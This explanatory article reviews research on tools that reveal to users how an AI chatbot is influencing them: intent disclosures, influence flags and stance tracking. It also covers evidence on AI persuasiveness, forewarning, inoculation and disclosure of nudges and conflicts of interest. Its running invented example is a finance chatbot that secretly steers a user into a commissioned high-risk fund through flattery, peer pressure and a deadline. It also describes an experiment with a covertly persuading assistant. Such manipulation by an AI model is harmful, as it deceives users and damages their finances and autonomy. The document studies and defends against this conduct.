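# Tools that show users how an AI conversation is influencing them

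## What are these tools, and what would count as success?

Some chat interfaces include tools that show users, during or just after a conversation with an AI system, how the system is influencing them. These tools may state what the system is trying to make users believe or do, mark replies that rely on flattery or false urgency, or chart how users' opinions have changed since the conversation began. Apart from simple notices that the user is talking to a machine, most of these tools are research prototypes, and researchers began testing them directly only in 2025 and 2026. It is not yet known whether they reduce manipulation or only make people more aware of it.

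In an invented case, Maya has £8,000 in savings and asks the chatbot in a money-advice app whether to leave it there. The company behind the app earns a commission on a high-risk fund and has instructed the chatbot to steer customers towards the fund without mentioning the commission. The chatbot compliments Maya on thinking ahead and tells her, truthfully, that the fund rose 31% last year. When she hesitates, it says that most people her age have already moved their savings and that the current terms end on Friday. By the seventh reply, she is asking how to open an account.

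| Tool | What Maya would see | What the tool's operator must know |
|---|---|---|
| Identity disclosure | "You are talking to an AI system." | That the chatbot is a chatbot |
| Intent disclosure | "This assistant is trying to move your savings into a high-risk fund. Its operator earns a commission." | The chatbot's instructions |
| Influence flag | A tag, "social pressure", under the reply about people her age | Which tactic that reply uses |
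| Conversation summary | "5 of 7 replies used a pressure tactic. 4 promoted the same fund." | Which tactic every reply uses, and to what end |
| Stance tracking | "A high-risk fund is right for my savings. Your rating at the start: 30. Now: 55." | Only Maya's own answers |

Maya learns nothing about the fund from identity disclosure. Flags and summaries can give some detail. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) built and tested an interface where clicking a tagged reply highlights the phrase in question and shows the name of the tactic and the hidden aim it may serve. Unlike the other tools, stance tracking requires no judgment about the chatbot. That makes it easy to build, but it also means Maya would see the same 25-point move if an honest adviser had persuaded her with good arguments.

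### Persuasion, manipulation and the disputed line between them

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) describes persuasion as changing people's minds by giving them reasons they can inspect and reject. Manipulation hides its aim or exploits weaknesses in judgment instead of offering reasons. Philosophers still disagree about which of these makes influence manipulative.

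Robert Noggle surveys the dispute in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026). One influential account defines manipulation as hidden influence, which the target does not notice and could not easily notice. This fits the commission that Maya has never heard of. It does not fit nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure well, because people ordinarily call these manipulation even though the target can hardly miss them. Other philosophers treat manipulation as trickery that leads someone into a false belief, a misplaced fear or guilt they have no reason to feel. The Friday deadline would qualify if the company made it up, but nagging would not. Accounts that define manipulation as pressure short of coercion include nagging but leave out quiet misdirection. A definition that accepts either trickery or pressure covers both, but it doesn't explain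 what the two have in common. Shlomo Cohen, whose 2025 book Noggle discusses, draws no boundary and instead places influences on a continuum, from clear cases of manipulation to clear cases of something else.

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) examine how to measure manipulation. They ask whether changing people raises the system's reward in training (incentive), whether its behaviour can be understood as planning towards some objective (intent), how covert the influence is, and whether it does harm. None of these is easy to observe. Tests for intent tend to need access to the system's goals and its model of the world, which researchers cannot read directly from a language model. Asking people whether they noticed an influence may prompt them to say yes. Judging harm requires a comparison with how the person would otherwise have fared, and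 for a change of political opinion that comparison depends partly on values.

They do take a position on covertness, arguing that influence is persuasion if the person is aware of it and meaningfully assents to it, and coercion if the person is aware of it but does not assent. By that definition, an open guilt trip, one of the standard examples of manipulation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, would not be manipulation.

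The definition of manipulation affects whether these tools count as successful. Suppose Maya reads an intent disclosure and buys the fund anyway. If manipulation has to be covert, the disclosure has ended it, even though she put her savings where the company wanted. If manipulation can also be open, through pressure or a false deadline, then it may still have worked on her, and the tool has failed. A designer who adopts the covertness definition can claim success with little effort. It seems safer to measure what happens to her beliefs and choices, whether or not the influence is called manipulation.

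The designer of an influence flag has less room to stay neutral, because they must choose which replies to flag. Whether a reply is true is a poor guide. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to keep you off a plane and tells you about real recent crashes, and the fund's 31% rise influences Maya in much the same way. Whether a reply appeals to emotion is no better a guide. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body sway people without giving them new information, and few people would object to them. A flag also can't mark every slanted presentation, because some slant is unavoidable. A surgeon has to mention either the survival rate or the death rate first, and a chatbot comparing two accounts has to put one of them at the top.

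Noggle reports that the philosopher Anne Barnhill argues that, for many practical purposes, people need not agree on what manipulation is. They can identify the specific feature of the influence that prompted the complaint and ask whether that kind of influence is a problem. A flag based on this approach would read "this reply sets a deadline and gives no evidence for it" rather than "this reply is manipulative". Maya can check whether the reply gives evidence for its deadline. Someone still has to choose which features to flag, and honest advisers mention deadlines too, but she can see what the flag is about and disagree with it.

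Intent disclosure has a different problem. In Maya's case, the company wrote down its aim, so there is a sentence to show her. But as Carroll and colleagues point out, a system can pick up manipulative habits without anyone intending it, by imitating human text that contains them or by learning in training that they win approval. Noggle describes an algorithm that tries out versions of a platform and keeps whichever raises purchases. Philosophers disagree over whether this is manipulation or only something similar. Either way, there is no instruction to quote, so an intent disclosure would have to rest on someone's inference about what the system tends to do.

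### What a tool might change

Maya may recognise the influence, meaning that she notices it or reports it when asked. She may trust the chatbot less, and her belief may shift less towards the fund. She may not comply with the advice to buy it, or she may close the app and ring her bank. Measuring discernment requires a second conversation, with an honest chatbot. If it correctly tells her that her savings account pays less than inflation, she should believe it. A tool that made her reject every reply would score perfectly with the crooked chatbot but harm her with the honest one, and researchers who tested the tool only with crooked chatbots could not detect that harm. Smith and colleagues also argue for distinguishing such outcomes, and add whether the chatbot stops once the user objects.

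People have room to improve at recognition, so a tool that worked would be useful. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) checked the claims that persuaders made in thousands of text conversations. The share of inaccurate claims barely correlated (r = 0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. But recognition is also the measure on which a warning label can most easily look effective, because the experimenter asks people whether they noticed something the label has just told them about.

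The best evidence suggests that belief shift and compliance are separate effects. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), chatbots argued for real petitions, and in the second experiment the conversation raised signing by 19.7 percentage points. The chatbot versions that most increased support for a petition were not the ones that collected the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across fifteen conditions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second. With so few conditions, a moderate correlation could have gone undetected, but other results also suggest that the effects are separate. Filling the conversation with information about the issue was among the best of the eight strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for producing signatures. Attitudes changed mainly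 among people who had not supported the cause, while signing rose mainly among people who already did.

A user who already liked the fund might barely change their opinion of it and still buy it before Friday. An experiment that recorded only opinions would count that user as protected.

### The arithmetic of belief shift

Belief shift is a person's rating of a statement after a conversation minus their rating before it. Maya went from 30 to 55 on a scale of 0 to 100, a shift of +25. One person's shift is weak evidence of a tool's effect, so experimenters compare groups. Suppose four people talk to the steering chatbot with no tool and shift by +25, +10, +5 and 0, a mean of 10 points. Four others have influence flags on their screens and shift by +12, +6, 0 and −6, a mean of 3. The flags have then reduced the mean shift by 7 points, or 70%.

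The percentage leaves out the size of the original effect. If the chatbot had moved people by 1 point on a hundred-point scale and the flags had cut this to 0.3, the reduction would still be 70%, but the benefit would be 0.7 points.

The percentage reduction is also sensitive to drift. People who rate the same statement twice do not always give the same answer. If ratings would have risen by 2 points after a chat about the weather, the steering accounts for only 8 points without the flags and 1 point with them, and the reduction becomes 88%. The difference between the groups is still 7 points, which is a good reason to look for that number first.

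Published results also need to be read in points as well as percentages. Smith and colleagues report 78% less belief shift among people who used their interface, a fall from 15.3 points to 3.3. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found a conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to be 52% more persuasive than a written message from the same model, a difference of 3.6 points. For the older GPT-4o, the difference was 41%, or 2.94 points. The 78% and 52% figures seem fairly close, but the first represents 12 points, more than three times as many as the second.

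### How far chatbots move people

The same 2025 experiments give the best sense of how much chatbots can shift opinion. They covered 19 language models and 707 political issues, and by Simon's count more than 42,000 people in the UK took part. Talking to a chatbot instructed to persuade moved opinion by about 10 points on average, relative to a control group. Simon compares this to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer and coming out lukewarm about it. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

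Chatbots have also been more persuasive than expert humans. In a 2026 contest run by Hackenburg and colleagues, chatbots beat debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of major international competitions, including four world champions, by 4.6 points. When people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity, the chatbot raised donations by about 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised them by under 7. The chatbots' effect on attitudes faded, however, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later.

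Chatbots appear to persuade by making many checkable claims, so a flag triggered by flattery, guilt and false urgency could miss the most persuasive conversations on record. The chatbots made about 37 such claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human typing speed and message length, the figure fell to about 12 and their advantage over the best-prepared debaters disappeared. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. In the 2025 experiments, too, telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, while some subtler psychological strategies did worse than simply telling it to be persuasive.

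All of these people had agreed to talk to a chatbot about a set topic, and the chatbot argued its case openly. A common fear is of an assistant that subtly promotes a view over months while helping with other things. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested such an assistant in a study of 3,160 people, who first had four weeks to get used to a general-purpose assistant. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant argued against each user's position on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up without arousing suspicion. Another group kept an unmodified assistant and, at the end, had a single conversation in which the AI openly argued against their position.

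Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, a standard deviation being the typical spread of people's answers. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36. Recast as votes on a monthly payment of $1,500, the effects are 1 percentage point and 21, and the 1 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. (The 21 looks larger than the half a point on a five-point scale that it comes from, because someone near the middle has to move only slightly to change sides.)

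In the experiment, the covert assistant could not say much because it was trying not to arouse suspicion. This limit counts against the usual argument that hidden influence is the greater danger because people cannot resist what they cannot see. The assistant brought up basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the covert group never encountered the subject. Sentences naming it came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open group. Even so, the covert group rated the assistant as slightly more biased than the control group did, and was less willing to keep using it.

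But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of secrecy, because the dose also differed and the researchers measured the open conversation's effect straight afterwards. A side experiment by Velez and colleagues is closer to Maya's situation, since its participants, like her, brought up the topic themselves. They were paid to discuss social media with the assistant, which had instructions to present social media favourably to some of them. Opinion moved by 0.168 standard deviations, five times the eight-week figure, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. Hidden influence is probably a larger risk when users ask about a topic than when an assistant gradually slips politics into other conversations, because a slanted adviser doesn't have to wait for an opening.

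People who had the open conversation were persuaded even though they recognized what the chatbot was doing. They rated it 1.55 standard deviations more likely to be trying to persuade them than people who had chatted about autumn did. The study doesn't show whether they would have been persuaded more if they hadn't noticed, because nobody had the same conversation with its purpose concealed.

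## Why should recognising a persuasion attempt help people resist it?

Recognising the persuasion attempt didn't protect the people who argued with the openly persuasive chatbot. The reasons for expecting recognition to help come mostly from marketing research. *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) describes how people learn what advertisers and salespeople are trying to do, and how they use that knowledge when someone tries to sell them something.

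The model divides a customer's knowledge into knowledge of the topic, the persuader and persuasion itself. Maya knows a little about savings accounts and almost nothing about high-risk funds. She knows the app's brand but has never heard of the commission. She has learned about persuasion from years of adverts and sales calls, and knows, for instance, that sellers sometimes invent deadlines to stop people shopping around. *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research* (Isaac and Calder, 2025) describes persuasion knowledge as an understanding of common marketing tactics, together with assumptions about what marketers hope to gain by using them.

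When the chatbot tells Maya that the current terms end on Friday, she first takes this as a fact about the fund. If it then occurs to her that the chatbot said this to hurry her, she starts to treat the statement as evidence about the chatbot. Friestad and Wright call this a "change of meaning". She may become less engaged in the conversation, wonder what the company wants, and give the deadline less weight. She may also stop thinking about the fund altogether. Friestad and Wright did not assume that people always use their knowledge of persuasion to resist it. A customer who recognises a car dealer's tactics may still want the car, and can learn something about both the car and the dealer from them.

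An influence flag would show users which tactic a sentence uses, so the model implies that flags should matter most when users would not have recognised the tactic themselves. Smith and colleagues interviewed 12 people while designing their interface, and the interviews fit this prediction. One participant had sensed that the chatbot was "trying to push me, but I didn't know how", and found that the tags made the pushing more apparent. But the early version of the chatbot was often so blatant that participants recognised the manipulation unaided and had little reason to open the explanations.

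Being in the middle of a conversation also makes it harder for users to make the link. Across four studies, Campbell and Kirmani (2000) found that customers busy dealing with a salesperson judged the salesperson more sincere than onlookers did, unless an ulterior motive was obvious. Maya is similarly busy reading, thinking about her savings and composing replies. A flag might give her something closer to the onlooker's view, but no information about the fund.

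### From recognition to resistance

Once Maya has recognised a tactic, she still has to act on that knowledge. *An Experimental Examination of Strategies for Resisting Persuasion* (Cameron, Jacks and O'Brien, 2002) examined five things people might do: argue against the message, remind themselves why they hold their own view, disparage the source, get angry, or assert that nothing will change their mind. Explanations of why warnings work have focused on arguing against the message, discounting the source, and a kind of defiance that psychologists call reactance.

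Counterarguing requires the most from the user. To counter the point about the fund's 31% rise, Maya would have to know that one good year is little guide to the next, or think to ask about fees. She would also need time, and enough interest in the answer to make the effort.

Discounting the source is easier, because the user only has to trust the chatbot less. But this defence is crude. It leads her to discount the chatbot's true statements too, and it may not help much against an argument that would look sound whoever made it. This is a serious limitation, because chatbots appear to persuade largely through checkable claims. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), a small experiment, suggests that people can trust a chatbot less and still be persuaded as much. Twenty-four people wearing virtual-reality headsets each had four conversations with a chatbot that argued against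 opinions they held. In two of the conversations, the chatbot received data on their heart rate and pupil size. Halfway through the experiment, the experimenter told participants that the chatbot could read these signals. They rated it as less persuasive after that, but there was no sign that their opinions moved less. Because the disclosure always came at the midpoint, boredom or practice could explain the lower ratings, and with only 24 people the study could easily have missed a modest protective effect.

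Reactance can help people resist persuasion even if they know nothing about the topic. According to the psychologist Jack Brehm, who proposed the theory in 1966, people who feel that someone is threatening their freedom to hold a view will reject the message to reassert that freedom. This should fail when the influence is too gentle for people to feel pushed. Users could also react this way to the tool itself, if they resent an interface that keeps telling them what to think. *Investigating the effects of sponsorship and forewarning disclosures on recipients' reactance* (2020) tested an advertising label combined with a separate warning about persuasion. The warning strengthened the label's effect on distrust and, through distrust, on reactance, though people who feel defiant may still change their opinion.

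### What warnings did in the laboratory

Since the early 1960s, psychologists have run experiments in which they warn people about persuasive speeches and essays. *Forewarned and Forearmed?* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) pooled the experiments in which the warning came before a message that contradicted participants' existing views, and expressed differences between groups in standard deviations.

| When experimenters measured opinion | Comparison group | Experiments | Where warned people stood |
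|---|---|---|---|
| Before the message | No warning | 20 | 0.37 closer to the message |
| After the message | Same message, no warning | 17 | 0.38 further from it |
| After, on topics with immediate personal consequences | Same message, no warning | 6 | 0.92 further from it |
| After, on topics with few such consequences | Same message, no warning | 6 | 0.01 further from it |
| After, with a distracting task following the warning | Same message, no warning | 3 | 0.20 closer, within the range of chance |
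| After the message | No warning and no message | 7 | 0.21 closer to the message |

Warnings therefore reduced persuasion in most of these experiments, but did not usually eliminate it. In one of them, by Fukada in 1986, warned participants ended up 0.54 standard deviations further from the message's position than unwarned participants, but 0.85 closer to it than people who received no message. This implies that the message alone shifted people by about 1.4 standard deviations, and that the warning removed roughly two-fifths of that effect.

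The most useful result for a designer is that warnings reduced agreement more when the topic mattered to people. In a 1979 experiment, Richard Petty and John Cacioppo gave students a message about a change in university policy that would take effect either soon or in the distant future. A warning of persuasive intent reduced agreement by 1.32 standard deviations among the 41 students who faced the change soon. Among the 75 for whom it was remote, the reduction was 0.17, which could have been chance. The pooled figure of 0.92 is less reliable than it looks, because the largest effects came from two experiments with only 10 or 20 people in each group, and one of the six experiments found an effect in the opposite direction. Still, a warning ought to work on a topic like Maya's savings, while someone chatting idly about social media has less reason to resist.

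Wood and Quinn concluded that warnings work mainly by making people think of reasons to keep the view they already hold. The failure of warnings after a distracting task supports this, as do three experiments in which warned participants wrote down their thoughts before the message arrived, where resistance averaged 0.64. In two of these, which Petty and Cacioppo published in 1977, warned students who listed their thoughts and then received the message ended up about three-quarters of a standard deviation further from its position than students who received neither warning nor message. A delay of a few minutes between warning and message was less useful alone, but it did increase resistance in three experiments on topics that participants cared about, presumably because they spent the time preparing.

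The evidence for reactance was weaker. If people resist because they resent being pushed, a warning that "this message is designed to change your mind" should produce more resistance than one that gives only the topic and the speaker's position. The two warnings had nearly the same effect, at 0.45 and 0.42. But few of the experimenters measured participants' motives directly, so Wood and Quinn had to infer them from the pattern of results.

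### When a warning moves people towards the message

Surprisingly, the first row of the table shows that people who expected a persuasive message shifted towards its position before receiving it. The shift was larger when they expected an expert (0.71) and disappeared when the experimenter cancelled the message. Wood and Quinn argue that people who expect to lose an argument shift their views in advance so that they won't feel gullible later. On topics with immediate personal consequences, people moved away from the message's position instead.

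This early concession does not seem to last. In a 1965 experiment by William McGuire and Susan Millman, warned participants moved 0.24 standard deviations towards the message before receiving it, but were indistinguishable from unwarned participants after receiving it. In chat interfaces, this effect can distort measurements of influence. Suppose an app warns Maya that its assistant is highly persuasive and only then asks for her opening rating of the fund. If the warning lifts that rating from 30 to 36 and she finishes at 55, stance tracking will show a shift of 19 points instead of 25. The warning will appear to have protected her, although it only raised her opening rating. Experimenters can avoid this by taking the first rating before any warning appears.

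It is risky to apply these experiments to chatbots because Wood and Quinn included only messages that opposed what participants already believed. They wanted to study how people defend an attitude, but people often ask a chatbot for advice because they don't have a view yet. Smith and colleagues built this into their interviews by offering topics that participants had said they were relatively unsure about. A user without a position has little to defend and fewer counterarguments ready.

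The other difficulty is timing. An influence flag usually appears under a reply that the user has already read, and Wood and Quinn left out studies in which the warning followed the message. Their results therefore don't show whether Maya can undo the effect of the Friday deadline once she has absorbed it. The same flag does forewarn her about the chatbot's next reply, and the older evidence gives some reason to hope that this will help her resist it.

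### Practising on a weakened example

Inoculation goes further than a warning by also giving people counterarguments. McGuire developed the theory in the early 1960s, by analogy with vaccination. An inoculation message usually warns people that someone will challenge their view, shows them a weak version of the challenge and then rebuts it. A version for Maya might show an invented seller saying that only two places are left, explain why sellers say such things, and suggest asking for the deadline in writing.

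In *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Inoculation Theory* (2010), John Banas and Stephen Rains combined 54 tests. People who received an inoculation message resisted a later attack on their attitudes 0.43 standard deviations better than people who received no message. They also resisted 0.22 standard deviations better than people who were only given more reasons for their existing view. The second comparison is more informative because both groups had spent time on the topic, but only the inoculated group had practised answering the other side.

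People resisted unfamiliar arguments about as well as those the inoculation had rebutted, so they were doing more than reciting prepared answers. It is therefore plausible that a few well-explained flags could help users notice a pressure tactic that the software misses. The protection seemed to fade after about two weeks, however, which favours a tool that appears during conversations over a single lesson beforehand. Contrary to the theory, Banas and Rains did not find that people who felt more threatened resisted more, so designers have little evidence for making flags alarming. All these findings measure how well people resisted persuasion, not how well they could tell manipulative arguments from fair ones.

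The 0.43 for inoculation is barely higher than the 0.38 for a plain warning. But the two figures come from different experiments with different messages, so the gap between them doesn't show how much the worked example adds.

### Labels that nobody sees

Readers can miss a label on a web page much more easily than laboratory participants can miss a warning that an experimenter reads aloud. Research on sponsored content (advertising that resembles the articles or videos around it) suggests that most readers do miss such labels. In *Going Native* (2016), Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans showed people an online news page containing a labelled sponsored article, and fewer than one in ten recognised it as advertising.

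Boerman and van Reijmersdal (2016), in *Informing consumers about 'hidden' advertising*, reviewed 21 studies and reached a similar view. Few people noticed the disclosures, but those who did began to see the content as persuasion. Some studies also found more critical reading, less favourable opinions of the brand or weaker intentions to buy, but others did not. People who notice a label may already have been more suspicious, so simply comparing them with everyone else will tend to overstate the label's effect.

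*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) covered 61 papers and gives a clearer picture of attitudes. Disclosure increased recognition and persuasion knowledge. It also made people think less well of the brand and find the content less credible. Friestad and Wright's model predicts roughly this sequence, and the meta-analysis is the best evidence here that a label alone can change attitudes outside the old forewarning experiments. It is weaker evidence about behaviour, because a reader can like a brand slightly less and still buy the product, just as chatbot users could change their attitudes to a cause without signing its petition.

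This research offers modest practical advice. Boerman and van Reijmersdal recommend that a disclosure stay on screen for at least three seconds and that any logo come with words explaining it. Position probably matters too. In Smith and colleagues' first prototype, a panel beside the conversation listed every tactic and hidden aim detected so far. Interviewees rarely used it and paid more attention to short tags directly beneath the replies.

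### "It works on other people"

Even a user who sees and understands the flag may decide that it doesn't apply to her. Brad Sagarin, Robert Cialdini and colleagues studied this problem in *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability* (2002). They taught students to distinguish advertisements that used a genuine authority, such as an expert speaking about their own field, from those that used a fake one, such as a model dressed as a stockbroker. After the training, students found the fake authorities less persuasive and the genuine ones more so. In a second study, the training also worked on new advertisements, and its effect lasted for some time outside the laboratory.

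The third study tested what it takes for people to apply the lesson to themselves. Some students were told that they were as vulnerable as anyone else. Others rated an advertisement and then learned that its expert was a fake, and that if they had found the advertisement even slightly convincing, it had fooled them. This demonstration made students much more resistant to advertisements with fake authorities, whereas just telling them they were vulnerable had little effect.

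Sagarin and colleagues got their best results by showing people that they had been gullible, which seems to conflict with Wood and Quinn's advice. Wood and Quinn thought the ideal warning would keep people's minds on the topic and away from the fear of looking gullible, since that fear seemed to lead people to concede in advance. The two can probably both be right. A student who has just fallen for a fake stockbroker, and has also learned how to spot the next one, has a better way to protect her pride than giving in. Just warning her that an expert is about to persuade her would not give her that alternative. If so, showing users that they have been influenced will probably help only when the tool also gives them something to do about it.

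A flag built on these findings would appear directly under the reply about Friday, before Maya could read the next one. It would highlight the deadline and, following Barnhill's approach, include a note that the chatbot gave no evidence for it. It might also show that her rating of the fund rose from 41 to 50 after that reply, which is closer to Sagarin's demonstration than a general statement that chatbots are persuasive. It could then include a question about what she would want to know about the fund if there were no deadline, with space for her answer, much as Petty and Cacioppo had students write down their thoughts.

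None of these researchers tested that combination, and parts of it might not work as intended. Rating her view after every reply would be tiresome, and a nine-point rise might reflect something Maya had worked out for herself. She also learns nothing about the topic from the flag. If she read a dozen accurate but one-sided facts about the fund, knowing its fees and its worst year would help her more than a lesson in persuasion.

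## Why do disclosed nudges and conflicts of interest often keep their force?

The forewarning experiments suggest that people resist an influence better once they know about it, but experiments on nudges mostly suggest that knowing makes little difference. A nudge changes how a form, menu or shop presents options, to steer people's choices without removing any option or changing prices much. Researchers have mostly studied defaults, the options that take effect if a person does nothing. In 2009 the philosopher Luc Bovens wrote that such techniques "typically work best in the dark". If he was right, telling people about a nudge should weaken it, and labelling a manipulative chatbot might weaken its influence too. Experimenters test his claim by telling some participants about the nudge and comparing their choices with those of the other participants.

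### A default on an end-of-life form

*Warning: You are about to be nudged* (Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues, 2015) asked about 760 people to fill in a hypothetical advance directive, a form on which people record what treatment they would want if they were dying and too ill to say. The participants were Carnegie Mellon graduates and New York Times readers, with an average age of about 50. The form asked them to choose an overall goal and then, for each of five treatments, to accept it, decline it in favour of comfort, or leave the decision to someone else. The treatments were cardiopulmonary resuscitation, dialysis, a feeding tube, intensive care and a ventilator.

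The experimenters had already ticked the answers on each form, choosing at random whether they favoured living as long as possible or comfort. Anyone who wanted a different answer had to tick another box and initial it. Some participants first read a disclosure that the research was about defaults, with an explanation of what a default is, a description of both versions of the form and instructions for changing an answer. The others read the same message only after completing the form. Everyone then filled in a second form with nothing ticked.

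| When participants chose | Chose comfort after a comfort default | Chose comfort after a life-prolonging default | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First form, no disclosure yet | 46.9% | 30.2% | 16.7 points |
| First form, disclosure beforehand | 50.7% | 41.2% | 9.5 points |
| Second form, disclosure after the first | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11.0 points |

These figures are averages over the five treatments. Advance disclosure cut the gap by about 7 points, or 43%. Loewenstein and colleagues acknowledge that it weakened the default, but they put more emphasis on the default's survival. To someone designing a warning, a 43% reduction from a short message would look like a fairly good result, although the estimate is rough.

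The table shows little sign of reactance. If people had resented the default, those whose forms favoured comfort should have chosen comfort less often after the disclosure, but they chose it slightly more often. In both groups, people who read the message first also left fewer decisions to someone else, about 22% instead of 28%. The message may have made them think harder about what they wanted.

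The last row is the closest to an influence flag, which users see only after reading the reply. Even with a blank form and an explanation of what had happened, people's answers differed by 11 points depending on which default they had seen earlier. They may have come to see the question differently, wanted to be consistent, or not bothered to reconsider.

The default had no effect on the overall goal, with or without disclosure, and more than three-quarters of participants chose comfort. People with a settled view apparently didn't need a warning to resist the default. That may not hold for patients making real decisions. When Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues (2013) gave real directives to 132 seriously ill patients, the defaults did influence the overall goals they chose (*Default Options In Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals*).

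### What the pooled experiments show

*Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) combined 117 comparisons from 23 publications with 15,855 participants, not including the end-of-life experiment. Disclosed nudges changed behaviour slightly more than covert ones, by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.23). Disclosure had no detectable effect on perceptions, reactions or intentions. The estimate was 0.04 (−0.05 to 0.13) for desirable outcomes such as trust in the source, and 0.05 (−0.01 to 0.10) for undesirable ones such as feeling that the nudge threatened one's freedom.

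The extra 0.12 may not be real. Two corrections for publication bias reduce it to −0.09 and −0.04, while a third raises it to 0.40. In preregistered comparisons, where researchers commit to their hypotheses in advance, it was 0.04 and could have been chance. Some studies also had a group that received no nudge. Bruns and colleagues used these studies to compare how well disclosed and covert nudges worked, and found no difference. It is fairly safe to conclude that disclosure does not usually destroy a nudge's effect, but it may weaken it modestly.

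That conclusion applies mainly to defaults, which account for 103 of the 117 comparisons. Only two comparisons came from field experiments. Both were on food choices, and together they showed almost no effect of disclosure (0.02). Most of the others took place online, with little or nothing at stake. A default such as a ticked box on a web form is also very different from a chatbot that can answer Maya's objections.

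### Did participants understand the disclosure?

A disclosed nudge might keep working because people never take in the disclosure. Michaelsen's *Transparency and nudging* (2024) found that few experimenters had checked whether participants did, and that in several studies only about half the participants or fewer could answer simple multiple-choice questions about the nudge. Many people also spot a nudge without help. In one experiment, 71% of students noticed a default that nobody had pointed out.

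Both problems make disclosure look less effective than it may be. Michaelsen describes two experiments in which about a third of participants noticed an undisclosed default and almost 60% noticed a disclosed one. Disclosure therefore led about 27 more people in every 100 to notice the default. If it had halved the default's effect on those 27 and done nothing for the rest, the average effect would have fallen by less than 15%, which a typical experiment could easily miss. But Michaelsen also cites a few studies in which people who demonstrably knew about the nudge behaved much like everyone else, so poor comprehension is probably not the whole explanation.

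The messages also disclosed different things. Some gave the purpose of the nudge, while others explained who was behind it or the psychology it relied on. Michaelsen suggests that a disclosure meant to prevent manipulation should at least tell people that a nudge is present and what it is designed to get them to do. Some of the messages did not do both. To meet this standard, a chatbot would need to combine an influence flag with an intent disclosure.

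Some messages were themselves persuasive. In many experiments the researchers did the nudging, often to get participants to answer extra survey questions without pay. One message told participants that by going along they would "guarantee that we will be able to accomplish our research objectives". People who rely on researchers to approve their work and pay them may well read that as an instruction. Bruns and colleagues suspect that such messages account for some of the largest positive effects.

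### Agreeing, not bothering and failing to resist

Even when people understand the message, a nudge may still work because they agree with the nudge's aim or don't think the choice is worth the effort of changing a box. They may also try to resist but be unable to. A warning tool has failed only in this last case, but most of these experiments recorded what people chose without establishing why.

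Disclosure may weaken a nudge less when people agree with its aim. In a study that Michaelsen reviews, people furnishing an imaginary flat chose fewer luxury extras when a message disclosed the default, but just as many environmentally friendly ones. In another, disclosure weakened a nudge towards a high-risk, high-payoff lottery. Maya's fund is more like the lottery than the green extras, so disclosure might help her more than the pooled results imply. But in a third study, disclosure reduced the share of people giving part of a small bonus to charity from 62% to 50%, and most people presumably approve of charity. Most studies found that disclosure had no effect, and some of these exceptions may be flukes.

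To test whether people can resist influence, experimenters need a task that rewards resistance and gives participants no reason to agree. Cain's doctoral dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes one that he ran with Don Moore. They asked 112 students questions such as the population of the United States, and more accurate answers improved students' chances of winning one of three $100 prizes. Each question came with a suggested answer that was 50% too high or 50% too low. For the population, which was 281 million, students saw either 422 million or 141 million. Some students read that the suggestions came from someone trying to push their answers up, and others that this person was trying to push them down. Others read that the numbers were random, or got a vague warning like those in companies' small print. The suggestions strongly influenced the answers, and none of the messages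 made a significant difference.

This is better evidence that people can know about an influence and still fail to correct for it. But a student who knows that 422 million is too high doesn't know by how much, and Maya would have the same problem with a slanted account of the fund. If she learns that the company made up the Friday deadline, however, she can ignore it. A default contains no false claim for people to stop believing, so nudge experiments may underestimate how much a flag helps against a lie.

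### Advisers who disclose and then exaggerate

An adviser has a conflict of interest when they gain from a choice that may be bad for the person they advise, as the app's owner does when Maya buys the fund. In Cain, Loewenstein and Moore's *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), the article on which part of the dissertation is based, disclosing the conflict made the advice worse.

The experimenters paired 147 students as advisers and estimators and showed them six jars of coins, worth $18.16 on average. Advisers examined each jar closely, knew that its value lay between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value. Estimators saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, read the suggestion and made their own estimate, earning more the closer they came. In one condition, advisers also earned more when the estimate was accurate. In the other two, advisers earned more when the estimate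 was too high. Estimators in one of these conditions did not know this, while those in the other were told in a note in large bold type under the suggestion.

| Average | Adviser paid for accuracy | Conflict hidden | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
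| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure raised the advisers' suggestions by another $4. Estimators moved only about $2.50 further from the advice than when the conflict was hidden, and that difference could have been due to chance. The estimators' errors grew significantly, and the fall in their earnings was on the edge of significance (p = 0.052).

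Cain offers two explanations for the worse advice. Advisers who expect people to discount what they say may exaggerate to make up for it. They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has already been warned, which he calls moral licensing.

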